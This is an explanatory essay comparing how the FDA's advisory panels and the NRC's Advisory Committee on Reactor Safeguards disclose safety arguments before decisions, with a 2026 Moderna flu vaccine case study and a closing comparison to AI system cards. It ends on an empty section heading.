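# Public disclosure before the decision: FDA advisory committees, the US reactor safeguards committee and AI deployment

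## The two committees and what it means to publish before a decision

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear reactor. Both agencies release the public part of the argument for approval before they decide, and both can ask a committee of outside experts to question it in an open meeting. Many other bodies that approve risky things give their reasons only afterwards. Reasons released before an approval seem easier to challenge, but if nobody has time to read them, they may do less good than a later document with all the data.

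### Who advises and who decides

At the FDA, agency officials make the decision. The company that applies (the sponsor) submits its trial results, and FDA scientists review them. For some products, the agency then convenes an advisory committee, or panel, of outside physicians, statisticians and other specialists, often with a patient or consumer representative. The committee discusses the evidence and usually votes on questions from the FDA. The officials consider the vote but don't have to follow it.

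A five-member commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, heads the NRC. The commissioners decide the most important cases and leave many others to the staff. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a standing body of outside reactor specialists, advises them. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, set up a first version of the committee in June 1947 and merged it with a second group, on reactor locations, in 1953. A 1957 act of Congress established the committee in law and made its reports public, and a 1974 statute moved it to the new NRC.

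The committee advises on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced a rule that would focus the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, so that the agency can meet the licensing deadlines in a presidential order. In the announcement, which Newsroom America carried as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, presented the change as a better use of scarce expertise. Presumably the NRC will also decide on some more familiar designs without the committee questioning them first.

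Neither committee can approve or block anything. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), now the U.S. Code chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), limits such bodies to advice unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, and leaves the action to a federal officer. The FDA can lawfully approve a drug a week after a panel votes unanimously against it. This weakness is useful for timing because it leaves an interval between the advice and the decision, when an outsider's objection could still change the result.

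### What the open-committee law requires

Congress passed FACA because federal advisory committees had multiplied and few people could tell what they were doing. In their Congressional Research Service overview, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) quote the Senate's concern that, without public scrutiny, private interests could influence the government's decisions through its advisers. Agencies reported 1,021 committees under the law in fiscal year 2023, 264 of them in the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.

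The act imposes two main duties. First, committees must meet in public, with advance notice in the Federal Register (the government's daily gazette). The implementing rules require at least 15 days' notice. Anyone may attend and file a written statement, and may speak if the agency's rules allow it. Second, the public must be able to inspect reports, drafts, studies and anything else that the committee wrote or received.

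This second duty makes advisory committees an exception in American law, under which federal agencies ordinarily publish after they decide. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records, but an agency may withhold "predecisional" papers, meaning drafts and internal advice written before a decision, on the theory that officials think more candidly in private. It may not use that privilege to withhold the decision itself. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied the rule to draft opinions by federal wildlife agencies. According to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, the drafts could stay secret because they were predecisional and deliberative.

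The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel considered how wide the exception is in *Disclosure of Advisory Committee Deliberative Materials* (1988). It reasoned that the privilege protects memoranda within and between agencies, and that an advisory committee is not an agency, so the committee's drafts and working papers must be open. But a privileged paper that an agency writes and then sends to its committee stays protected. On that reading, an agency could show its advisers a frank staff analysis and withhold it from everyone else. The public can therefore read the FDA staff's view of a drug before a panel meets partly because of the agency's policy, as well as because of the statute.

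FACA sets no fixed deadline for releasing the papers, so the courts had to decide when they are due. In February 1991 a reporter for *Food Chemical News*, a trade newsletter, asked for two draft reports that a committee on the FDA's operations was about to discuss. The committee's director refused and sent him to the freedom-of-information office, and the newsletter sued. Judge Edwards (1992), in *Food Chemical News v. Department of Health and Human Services*, held for the federal appeals court in Washington that papers outside the FOIA exemptions must be available before or on the day of the meeting whenever practicable, without anyone having to file a request. He reasoned that an open meeting is of little use to people who cannot follow the discussion. The ruling came nearly 22 months after the meeting for which the reporter had wanted the drafts, and by then the committee had issued its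 final report and dissolved.

The FDA's drug center adopted the same reading in *Disclosure of Materials Provided to Advisory Committees* (1999), for meetings from January 2000 onward.

Some material stays closed at every stage. FOIA exempts properly classified matters. It also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and in a reactor or drug application this proprietary information can include manufacturing methods and design details. An agency head can close part of a committee meeting on similar grounds listed in the open-meetings section of the U.S. Code, but must give the reasons in writing. Congress evidently thought early publicity could do harm, since one of those grounds lets an agency close a session if premature disclosure would seriously frustrate something it proposes to do. The agency cannot use this ground once it has made the proposal public, or where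 another law requires it to do so before acting.

The act does not cover subcommittees that report only to their parent committee, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, although an agency can choose to open them, as the NRC generally does for ACRS subcommittees. Congress's audit office found in 2020 that some committees had not met the legal requirements for keeping minutes.

### Where the decision falls

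Almost any approval passes through five stages. Somebody applies, the agency's staff review the application, advisers give their views, an official decides, and people start to use what was approved. The relevant documents appear at different stages.

| Stage | A new drug at the FDA | A new reactor at the NRC | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Trial data, ordinarily confidential | Application, minus proprietary parts | Pre-decision, where public |
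| Staff review | Reviewers' analyses, mostly internal | Staff questions and draft findings | Pre-decision, where public |
| Advice | Briefing documents, panel discussion and vote | Meeting papers, discussion, ACRS letter | Pre-decision |
| Decision | Approval letter, or a complete response letter | Permit or license, with the reasons for it | Post-decision |
| Use | Safety reports, label changes | Inspection and incident reports | Post-decision |

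A briefing document is the written analysis, by the sponsor or by FDA staff, that panel members receive before a meeting. In a complete response letter, the FDA tells a sponsor that it is not approving the application and explains why. An ACRS letter is that committee's published report to the NRC on an application, a rule or a safety question. The staff safety evaluation is the NRC staff's finding on whether an application meets the rules. It is harder to classify as published before or after the decision, because the final version for a new reactor usually comes out after the ACRS has given its advice, when the staff have reached their conclusion but the commissioners have not yet voted.

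*Pre-decision disclosure* means publishing the arguments and evidence for a decision while the decider can still choose otherwise. *Post-decision disclosure* means publishing the reasons after the decider has chosen. A regulator that approves a drug in March and publishes its reasoning in April has made a post-decision disclosure, even if no patient takes the drug until June. The reasoning may still help doctors who read it before then, but a critic who finds an error now has to get the approval reversed.

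Some disclosures don't fall clearly before or after a decision. The NRC is issuing its new rule on the ACRS as a "direct final rule", which will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The agency has therefore made a decision that it could still reverse. Some decisions also come in sequence. Under the older of the NRC's licensing routes, a company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it, so the reasons for the construction permit are disclosed after the decision on building but before the decision on operating.

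### What makes an argument open to challenge

Publishing early is a matter of dates. Whether anyone can do something with what comes out depends on more than that. An argument is *open to challenge*, in the sense that matters here, when four things hold:

1. Outsiders can see the argument.
2. They have the time and the data to test it.
3. They have a channel to whoever decides.
4. The decider is still uncommitted, and is expected to answer.

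In an invented case, a company wants to sell a large battery for people's garages. On Monday evening the regulator posts a 300-page analysis which concludes that the battery will not catch fire, and on Wednesday it holds a hearing where anybody may speak for three minutes. An engineer suspects that the company ran its tests only at room temperature. The analysis doesn't include the test logs, so she cannot check, but she raises the point at the hearing. On Friday the regulator approves the battery and does not mention her. She could read the regulator's argument and respond before the decision, but she had neither the time nor the data to prove her suspicion, and the regulator did not have to answer her. If the regulator had instead approved the battery without a hearing and published the analysis a week later with every log attached, the engineer could have spent a month on the logs and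 proved that she was right. But by then the batteries would have been in people's garages and the regulator would have had an approval to defend.

Publishing after a decision offers more time and data than publishing before it, so comparing the two requires evidence. A regulator could get the benefits of both by posting the logs two months before the hearing, but material published before a decision tends to be less detailed and to come out late in the process.

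FACA meets the first item on the list fairly well and the others less well. It requires 15 days' notice of the meeting and its agenda, but the papers may lawfully arrive on the day. Around 2001, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, the FDA was withholding panel papers from the public until 24 hours before a meeting. The agency explained that panel members needed the papers as soon as possible, while the public's copies often had to be redacted first. The FDA now aims to release them two business days before a meeting. A journalist can find the most worrying paragraph in a briefing document in a day, but a statistician can't rerun an analysis in that time, even with the patient-level data. The act gives her a right to that data only if the committee itself wrote or received it.

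FACA lets a member of the public file a written statement with an advisory committee, and speak to it if the agency's rules allow, but the committee does not make the decision. A federal officer must attend the meeting, which helps, but may not be the person who signs the approval. That officer, or another the agency designates, must also approve the agenda and either call the meeting or agree to it. An agency that doesn't want a question discussed publicly can therefore often leave it off the agenda, unless another law requires the committee to consider it.

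The duty to answer is the weakest of these requirements. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report, the president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about it, or why he will do nothing. Stuessy and Marchsteiner point out that FACA places no comparable duty on those who receive advice from other committees, and neither the FDA's panels nor the ACRS advises the president. Any reply to their members, or to the people who spoke at their meetings, has to come from some other rule or from the agency's usual practice. An open-meetings law also cannot ensure that the official making the decision is still undecided. An official may have settled on approval weeks before the panel meets, and the record of the meeting would look much the same.

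### Safety cases

At both agencies, the material open to challenge is a long argument supported by a lot of evidence. Engineers call the general form a *safety case*, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a top-level claim, such as that the garage battery will not burn a house down, and breaks it into smaller ones: the cells rarely overheat, a sensor cuts the current when they do, and the casing contains a fire if the sensor fails. Test results or calculations support each smaller claim. The stated use is part of the argument because a casing that is adequate in a garage may be inadequate in an aircraft hold.

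When the argument is laid out this way, a critic can see which part to challenge. The engineer at the hearing was challenging one piece of evidence (the temperature of the tests) for one claim (that the cells rarely overheat). If she was right, the regulator would have to ask whether the sensor and the casing could support the conclusion without that evidence. A reactor application has much the same structure. A drug application follows it more loosely, because the sponsor argues that the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular group of patients, not that the harms are negligible.

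Companies that develop large AI models have begun to write similar safety arguments, but they mostly publish them on the day of release or later, in reports called system cards, so the public first sees the reasoning after the decision. The company that makes the argument usually also decides whether to release the model. This raises the question of whether something like the FDA's panels or the reactor committee could expose a weak argument while the developer could still hold the model back.

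## What the FDA publishes before a panel votes

The FDA set a single timetable for releasing its panel papers sixteen years after the *Food Chemical News* ruling of 1992. Its drug center adopted the court's reading for meetings from January 2000, and the FDA relied on a regulation that gives it discretion to release data from a pending application. Draft policies for biological products, including vaccines, and for medical devices followed in 2001. In August 2008 the FDA replaced all three drafts with one guidance document, *Advisory Committee Meetings*, in which it said it intends to post the public version of the papers at least two full business days before the day of the meeting.

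The guidance does not bind the agency. If something prevents posting, the FDA falls back on handing out paper copies at the meeting itself.

### From the invitation to the decision

The FDA usually chooses whether to take an application to a panel, and that choice also determines whether the public will see the evidence early. Summaries of trial results may count as confidential commercial information while a review is under way. Under the guidance, the FDA treats them as releasable at the time of a meeting, because a committee often can't judge a product without them and everybody expects an open discussion. If there is no meeting, the summaries ordinarily stay confidential until the agency has decided.

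When the FDA wants a panel, it aims to tell the sponsor roughly 55 business days (eleven weeks) before the meeting. A sponsor that claims any of its material is confidential should submit two versions 42 business days before the meeting, one complete and one with the deletions marked, and explain in detail why each deleted part is exempt. The FDA gives its final decision on the deletions at least 28 business days before the meeting. A sponsor that claims no confidentiality can submit its material as late as 22 business days before the meeting, which gives it four more weeks to write.

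If the FDA refuses to delete a passage from the public version of a company's document, the company can remove it from the document itself, but then the panel members won't read it there either. The company can also sue, in which case the FDA withholds the disputed material and may postpone the meeting.

Between 21 and 14 business days before the meeting, the panel members receive the complete papers, including confidential parts that they may not discuss in open session. In the same period, the FDA sends its own document to the sponsor, who can object to the release of anything it considers confidential. The agency plans to settle those objections and, seven business days before the meeting, pass the public versions to the office that posts them. The public versions should therefore be finished a week before the two-day rule requires them to be posted.

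Outsiders can send written comments to a docket, which is a public file for the meeting, or register to speak at the meeting's open public hearing. At the meeting, the sponsor and the FDA's reviewers present their cases and take questions. After the hearing, the panel members discuss the agency's questions and vote at the same time, so that nobody can follow a colleague's lead. They then explain their votes aloud, which helps because a member who votes "yes" may have conditions or serious doubts. A recording or transcript preserves what they said. FDA officials then decide on the application, often weeks or months later.

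### What the papers contain and leave out

The sponsor's briefing document argues for approval. The FDA staff's document covers what the reviewers found and where they want advice. In June 2026, the FDA published both for Moderna's flu vaccine, which uses messenger RNA, the technology behind the company's COVID-19 shot.

Moderna's *mRNA-1010 Influenza Vaccine for Adults ≥50 Years Old* (2026) is about 95 pages long and covers the burden of flu, the design of the vaccine and its trials, the results by age group, and the side effects. The FDA's staff briefing document (2026) covers the same trials at similar length, but it opens with the points the staff wanted advice on and the questions the panel would vote on.

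In the main trial, Moderna randomly assigned 40,805 people aged 50 and over to its vaccine or a standard-dose flu shot and followed them through the 2024–25 season. In the main analysis, 411 of the 20,179 people who received Moderna's vaccine had laboratory-confirmed flu, compared with 557 of the 20,124 who received the standard shot. Moderna reported a relative efficacy of 26.6% (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.4), or about a quarter fewer cases.

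The FDA's reviewers found no major deficiencies in the efficacy data, but they raised four issues:

- US health officials prefer stronger vaccines for people aged 65 and over, so beating a standard-dose shot proves less in that group.
- Only 60 participants caught influenza B (25 against 35), too few to be confident that the vaccine did better against it.
- The trial covered a single season.
- For people aged 65 and over, the case for approval rested mainly on a second trial, of 3,003 people, which compared the vaccine with a high-dose shot by measuring antibodies and not illness.

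An outside statistician could have checked some of this from the tables. The case counts alone give a relative efficacy of 1 − (411/20,179) ÷ (557/20,124), or about 26.4%. That is close to the reported figure, which comes from a model that adjusts for age group and earlier vaccination. She couldn't have rerun the model, because that requires each participant's age group, vaccination history and date of illness. She also couldn't have checked whether Moderna had classified the cases correctly.

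The FDA does not publish most of a sponsor's application before an advisory committee votes. It generally releases summaries of safety and effectiveness data, trial protocols, statistical analyses and the proposed label, unless the sponsor shows that release would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The agency's guidance treats "raw data", meaning complete sets of case report forms or line-by-line listings, as exempt from disclosure, along with manufacturing processes, quality-control information, product failure rates and supplier names. A critic can therefore learn a good deal about a trial's design but very little about the risk of contaminated batches.

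The staff also limit their document to the issues they want the panel to discuss. The FDA warned in a disclaimer at the front of the Moderna document that the package might not cover every issue relevant to its final recommendation, and that issues the panel never discussed could affect the outcome.

The FDA staff's account of the vaccine's development leaves out the agency's refusal to review Moderna's application in February 2026. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Declines to Review Moderna's mRNA-1010 Flu Vaccine Application Citing Comparator Concerns*, Vinayak Prasad, who then directed the agency's center for biological products, gave the standard-dose comparison shot as the only reason. Moderna posted his letter online. The agency reversed itself days later amid a public backlash, Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported. Moderna's regulatory history also omits the refusal, mentioning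 only "discussions" with the agency before the FDA accepted the application. Someone who read only these accounts would have learned that the comparison shot was a concern, but not that the FDA had treated it as disqualifying four months earlier.

The February episode also counts in favor of post-decision disclosure. The reasons came out only after the FDA had decided, and the agency still backed down within days. But the challenger was the applicant, which, unlike most outside critics, had all the data and a great deal of money at stake.

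### One document or two

Since 2018 several FDA divisions have encouraged sponsors to combine their briefing document with the agency's. The sponsor writes its account of the evidence, and the FDA adds its position in highlighted passages. Nathan Gede's *To Join Or Not To Join* describes the format and explains why many sponsors avoid it. Gede works for 3D Communications, a consultancy that prepares sponsors for panels, so he is arguing his clients' side.

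The joint document is limited to 30 pages plus 10 of appendices, while separate documents have no limit. Moderna and the FDA wrote separate documents that totaled more than 180 pages. A joint document is much easier to get through for a reader who has two days. It also puts the agency's answer next to each claim, so the reader doesn't have to match a table in one document with a doubt about it in another.

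Gede objects to the timing and to the sponsor's lack of a right of reply. A sponsor must submit its part of a joint document at least two months before the meeting, compared with 22 business days for a separate one. At that stage it often doesn't know what concerns the reviewers, because it typically learns this from the FDA's own document about 20 days before the meeting. The page limit adds to the difficulty, since a company guessing at the questions wants to cover everything. Once the FDA has added its counterpoints, the sponsor can't answer them in the document before the panel reads it. Gede would prefer the practice of the FDA's device center, where each side comments on the other's draft before anything goes to the panel.

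These complaints are fair from a company's point of view, but outsiders have a different interest. If the company and the reviewers already agree, a shared document can leave readers unsure whose judgment they are reading, a problem that arose with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Gede doesn't consider that exchanging drafts could make this worse by letting the two sides privately settle a disagreement the public would have wanted to see.

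### Moderna's calendar

The FDA's *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2026) announced the June meeting nearly four weeks ahead, but the public could not read the briefing documents for most of that time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Briefing documents public? |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | FDA accepts the application for review | No |
| May 22 | FDA publishes the meeting notice | No |
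| June 8, noon | Deadline for registering to speak | No |
| June 12 | Last day for comments that the panel will receive | No |
| June 16 | FDA posts the briefing documents | Yes |
| June 17 | Docket closes | Yes |
| June 18 | Panel meets and votes | Yes |
| August 5 | FDA approves the vaccine | Yes |

Anyone who wanted to speak had to register by June 8, eight days before the documents appeared, and describe the general nature of their evidence or arguments. Written comments had to arrive by June 12 to reach the panel. Someone who found an error in the documents on June 16 could still write to the FDA until the end of June 17. The agency said it would consider late comments, but it did not promise to pass them to the panel.

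Some people had to comment without seeing the analysis. *FDA Public Comment Opportunity* (2026), an advocacy newsletter, offered its readers a sample comment dated June 14. The points it suggested had to be general, such as the need for better flu vaccines and for reviews based on expert input.

Two days was enough time for reporters and investors to act on the briefing documents, though they evidently did not all draw the same conclusion from a quick reading. Shortly before noon on June 16, Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* that agency scientists were skeptical about the evidence of benefit. About an hour later, Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Up After Favorable Read on Flu Shot in FDA Briefing Docs* (2026) reported that Moderna's shares had risen as much as 10%, and quoted an analyst who found the same document balanced.

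Public Citizen managed to use the staff document at the hearing. Its researcher Michael Abrams, in *Testimony to the FDA about a biologic drug application for mRNA-1010*, cited the copy he had read on June 17. He supported approval in both age groups, repeated the staff's concern about the comparison shot for older people, and asked that the follow-up study finish on schedule. The testimony was competent but offered no new analysis of the data, and he probably couldn't have produced one overnight.

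The FDA's agenda for the *193rd Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2026) allotted an hour each to Moderna, the FDA's reviewers, the public hearing and further questions. The members then had an hour to discuss the evidence and vote. Alvarado (2026) reported in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* that they voted 9–0 that the flu vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 50 to 64, and were also unanimous for those aged 65 and over. One member, Stanley Perlman, called the data "very convincing".

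Forty-eight days later, the FDA approved the vaccine for people aged 50 and over. For those aged 65 and over, it granted only accelerated approval, which rests on a stand-in measure (here, antibodies) reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In its approval letter (2026), the agency required Moderna to test the vaccine against a high-dose shot in that group and submit a final report by May 2030. It also recorded Moderna's commitment to analyze influenza B further. The FDA's staff had raised both subjects in the briefing document.

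The August decision closely followed a plan written before the panel met, so the panel should not be credited with these conditions. In February, the FDA had accepted the plan for two kinds of approval as a basis for review. Moderna submitted the protocol for the required trial on May 22, the day the meeting notice appeared. Because the panel voted unanimously for the plan, its vote doesn't show whether a vote against it would have changed the result.

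### How open to challenge the procedure is

The procedure is best at letting outsiders see the argument. Before the vote, anyone could read Moderna's case, the FDA staff's doubts about it and the questions for the panel. Without the staff document, readers would have had only the company's account of its trial.

The obvious weakness is how little time the public had to read the papers. On the guidance's timetable, panel members would have received theirs by May 29, almost three weeks before the meeting, while the public had only Tuesday and Wednesday. Some of this gap looks avoidable. The public versions were due to be ready seven business days before the meeting. If the FDA had posted them then, on June 9, critics would have had three days to write to the panel, and the reviewers wouldn't have had to work any faster. Moving the deadline for speakers by a few days would also have helped.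 But extra time would not have given outside statisticians the patient-level records.

Outsiders can reach the agency through the docket and the hearing, since the FDA runs both and its reviewers take part in the meeting, but they may not get an answer. The FDA's *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum* (2026), which the agency completed on the day of approval, is about 120 pages long, and its section on the panel meeting takes up less than a page. Abrams could see from the approval letter that the follow-up study had a schedule, but the guidance gave him no right to a reply. According to the staff document, officials would make no final determination until they had considered the panel's input, but an outsider had little means of checking whether they were still undecided.

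The FDA can choose not to convene a panel, which matters more than any of these limits because without a meeting there are no briefing documents, hearing or vote. The June meeting was the vaccine committee's first review of a new vaccine application since 2023 (Kim, 2026, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*). The FDA's *2026 Meeting Materials, Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2026) lists three other meetings that year, all about which strains flu or COVID-19 vaccines should target. Abrams spent part of his time at the hearing urging the agency to use its panels more.

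This freedom could also bias which arguments the public sees. An agency that disliked criticism could send its strongest applications to panels and decide the doubtful ones alone. There is no evidence that the FDA chose Moderna's application for that reason, and the application had already drawn public attention after the February reversal. But the agency could meet every deadline in its guidance and still approve a contested product without publishing any of the evidence first.

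## How the reactor committee reviews in public

The NRC can't skip its committee as easily as the FDA can skip a panel. When a company applies to build or operate a power reactor, the ACRS has to review the application and publish a report, however confident the agency's staff are. But since May 2025 a presidential order has limited the committee to the work the law requires, and the committee now settles some questions in phone calls and short private exchanges.

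### What the law requires

Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act define the committee's job. Section 29, reprinted in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, creates a committee of up to fifteen members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. They review the safety studies and license applications that the Commission refers to them, advise on hazards and standards, and do any other work the Commission gives them.

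Section 182b requires the Commission to refer the biggest applications to the committee. The NRC regulation in CustomsMobile's *Hearings and report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* covers every application for a construction permit or operating license for a commercial reactor or a testing facility (a large research reactor). Another NRC regulation, *Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2007), adds applications to certify a standard design that companies can build at many sites. The Commission may decide whether to refer an amendment to an existing permit or license.

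The committee's report on a permit or license becomes part of the application's record, and the public can read all of it except material classified for security reasons. Congress imposed this rule in the 1957 act, after the Atomic Energy Commission approved a reactor in 1956 and withheld the committee's doubts about it.

### From the safety report to the decision

On June 4, 2026, the committee finished reviewing a construction permit application for the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor, at Clinch River, Tennessee. The next day, at a public meeting, three of its members gave the commissioners an unusually frank account of how such a review now runs. The transcript is the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026).

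An application like this one is based on a safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant and its site and argues that the design will keep people safe from radiation. For a construction permit, the company files a preliminary version that can run to 1,000 pages. The NRC staff first check whether the application is complete enough to accept. Once they accept it, an 18-month review period begins, and they compare the report, chapter by chapter, with the agency's rules and guidance.

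Committee members question the applicant and the staff in subcommittee meetings. Most of the committee's meetings are open, and anyone may ask to make an oral statement, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The Clinch River reactor needed only one or two meetings because engineers already understand boiling-water reactors well, but an unfamiliar design takes more. Once the staff have a final safety evaluation with no open items, the members meet with them to review its conclusions.

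The full committee then drafts its letter in open session. David Petti, the vice chairman, told the commissioners that people find letter writing awful, but that the members reach consensus by talking out each issue. A member who still disagrees can attach comments to the letter. The letter goes to the NRC's chairman, and the staff ordinarily answer its recommendations in writing.

At this stage of the Clinch River review, the members asked how the staff were tracking the analyses that the applicant had promised to supply later, with its application for an operating license. The committee can press for flexibility as well as caution. Its letter also urged the staff to apply their guidance for water-cooled reactors less rigidly, since an innovative design of that type deserves the same latitude as a more exotic one.

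The commissioners make the final decision on a permit like this one. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, even if nobody contests the permit. An NRC rule of April 2026 loosened the procedure by removing two provisions that specified which environmental findings the presiding officer had to make.

An outsider following a reactor application therefore gets a different kind of opening from one following a drug.

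| | FDA panel | Reactor committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it sees an application | Usually the FDA | Congress, for new reactor permits and licenses |
| Time spent on one application | Usually one day | Months, over one or more meetings |
| When outsiders can read the applicant's case | About two business days before the meeting | Often months before, minus proprietary parts |
| What it produces | Votes on the agency's questions, with spoken explanations | One letter with reasons and recommendations |
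| How disagreement appears | Split votes | Comments attached to the letter |

The most important difference is how much time outside experts have to respond. An engineer who suspects a flaw in a reactor's cooling system can read the application, listen to the committee members question the company about it, and write to the NRC before the staff finish their review. A statistician has a weekend at most under the FDA's timetable.

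The reactor committee also has more continuity than FDA panels, which can have long-serving members but typically see a product once. The committee expects to review the same design again when the company applies to operate it, and its members plan to start by rereading their own letter on the construction permit. The members work part-time, but they have full-time staff whose duties include preparing them for technical discussions, according to the NRC's page on the committee's leadership and staff. The transcript of the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), held in July, lists nine members, compared with twelve five or six years earlier. The NRC (2026) had advertised for new candidates in May.

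The letter has one disadvantage compared with a vote. Anyone can understand a 9–0 vote, and it is hard to vote "no" vaguely. But a group that has to agree on every sentence of a letter may soften a serious objection until only specialists notice it, unless the objecting member writes separately.

### The charge of duplication and delay

Until recently the committee mostly reviewed applications chapter by chapter, as the staff do, and late in the process. Craig Harrington, one of the three members at the June meeting, said that the committee typically waited until the staff had a final safety evaluation, at least for each chapter. Commissioner Douglas Weaver, who had dealt with the committee both on the NRC staff and in industry, remembered the process as "running the gauntlet". He said that because the committee's review came at the end, all of it added to the time needed to get a license.

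The committee's chairman, Gregory Halnon, recalled going before the committee for a license renewal when he worked in industry. He said a subcommittee chairman asked him for something to put in the report so that the committee would seem to have done its job.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, had recommended many of the later changes. It wanted the committee to concentrate on novel issues that matter for safety, merge duplicative subcommittee and full committee meetings, and reserve meeting dates in advance. It also suggested that the Commission refer specific technical questions to the committee before a review began.

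The members reply that they do a different job from the staff, who check whether each part of an application complies with the rules. The committee examines whether the argument for the whole plant is coherent. That argument is a safety case in all but format. The committee starts with three functions that any reactor must perform: controlling the heat it generates, removing that heat, and keeping radioactive material inside. Then it looks for new fuels, coolants, materials or components that could undermine one of them.

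Petti gave an example of how the two approaches can differ. An established company had compared its computer model of reactor physics with 100 or 200 benchmark cases and matched them all within 2%. A company with a new type of reactor had about three and a half usable benchmarks. The second company would fail a checklist, but Petti thought it was better to ask how much the plant's safety would be affected if the model were wrong.

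He also gave an example of a useful second look, in which the committee reviewed the developer X-energy's work on its reactor's source term (the radioactive material that could escape in an accident) and found that "they missed some big stuff". The people responsible admitted that they hadn't thought about the problem that way, and the committee explained it in its letter so the staff could follow up. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and he was defending the committee when he described it. But a review organized by chapter could plausibly miss this sort of error.

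None of this resolves the complaint about delay, because a worthwhile review can still come at the wrong time. The committee's remedy was to start its reviews earlier.

### Reviewing alongside the staff

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. According to the NRC, the order requires the committee's functions to be "reduced to the minimum necessary" for its statutory duties and its reviews to focus on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. Halnon told the commissioners that the committee had already been moving in this direction and that the order sped up the change.

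The committee wrote a checklist almost immediately. For each document, the members first ask whether the law requires them to review it, then which parts are new enough to deserve attention. Every member used to read a document before the committee discussed whether to review it. Now one member with the right expertise makes a recommendation, and the committee can decide on five or six documents in a meeting. The public can see the results in ACRS (2026), a published record of the documents the committee considered in July, including technical reports and draft staff guidance.

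The committee also screens the parts of each reactor application. If it has reviewed a component before, it checks what the component does for the safety of the plant but doesn't usually reopen the technical details. Harrington noted that a familiar part in a new use can still count as novel. For a later copy of an approved reactor, the members would check whether the new site falls within the conditions the design allows for, but would not review the reactor itself again. When they review possible accidents, they follow the radioactive material until it no longer threatens anyone, and leave evacuation plans to other agencies.

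The new procedure begins as soon as the NRC accepts an application. The committee members list the parts they consider novel and discuss them with the staff in a short, informal meeting that is closed to the public. They agree with the applicant on a series of public meetings and send questions ahead so that people arrive ready to answer. The first public meeting covers the whole safety case, later ones cover the difficult parts, and the last comes after the staff have finished their evaluation.

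In June the members showed the commissioners that several reviews had taken fewer days of public meetings than earlier ones, and said they expected this to continue. They haven't set a target. Halnon warned against overinterpreting the decline, because the committee had also finished some very large projects.

The committee has replaced some of its meetings with conversations. Where it would once have convened a subcommittee to discuss a document, it may now arrange a one-hour phone call with the staff about the one question that concerns it. It also holds what it calls "engagements", in which specialists from both sides talk for 30 or 45 minutes. An ACRS letter of July 24, 2026, about a proposed overhaul of the NRC's licensing rules, mentions closed engagements of this kind. The open-meetings law allows them because it exempts subcommittees. The NRC's *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* explains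 that the committee had already revised its subcommittee procedures in 2025 to fit a different executive order, on presidential supervision of agencies.

### Earlier advice and fewer listeners

The case for the new procedure is that advice is more useful before people have made up their minds. Harrington argued that if the committee spots a serious problem early, the NRC still has ample time in its review to resolve it. This seems right, because staff who have just finished a favorable evaluation have a conclusion to defend, and a company that has spent another year on its design has more to lose by changing it.

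The committee's early advice, however, depends on how much analysis the applicant has submitted. Petti said that many construction permit applications now contain less detailed analysis than those for the existing reactors did, and he described some of the supporting reports as "a plan for a plan". Applicants leave the missing analysis until the operating license review, when the plant is largely built and changes cost far more. For new kinds of reactor, he expects that second review to be harder, and it may need more people to finish on time.

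The public learns less when a phone call replaces a meeting. Suppose a committee member doubts that a valve will open at high temperature and asks the staff about it by phone. Their explanation satisfies the member, and the subject never comes up in public. An outside engineer with the same doubt can't tell that anyone has considered it, and she has no chance to notice if the staff's explanation was wrong.

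Halnon told the commissioners, as praise, that "a lot of the value doesn't make it to the letter", because it comes out in the earlier exchanges. For an outsider, this is a problem. Petti had said earlier in the meeting that members of the public who listen in are grateful to the committee, even when they can't follow the engineering, because they see it challenge the applicant and the staff.

Sending questions in advance gets better answers, because engineers can look up numbers instead of guessing. But it has a similar drawback. Halnon also said that the committee judges an applicant partly by whether it anticipated the questions and brought people who could answer them, and a company that has the questions beforehand will pass that test more easily.

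The committee can now reach the staff earlier, but outsiders hear less of what it tells the staff. It could share more by publishing a paragraph after each call with the question and the answer, which would use up only a little of the time saved.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the reviews have become better or worse. Only commissioners and committee members spoke at the June meeting, and most of them congratulated each other on reform. When two commissioners asked how the committee measured its success, Halnon said its first test was whether it met the schedule. He planned to have observers compare the committee's conduct with its stated aims later in the year.

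### What applicants keep out of the public file

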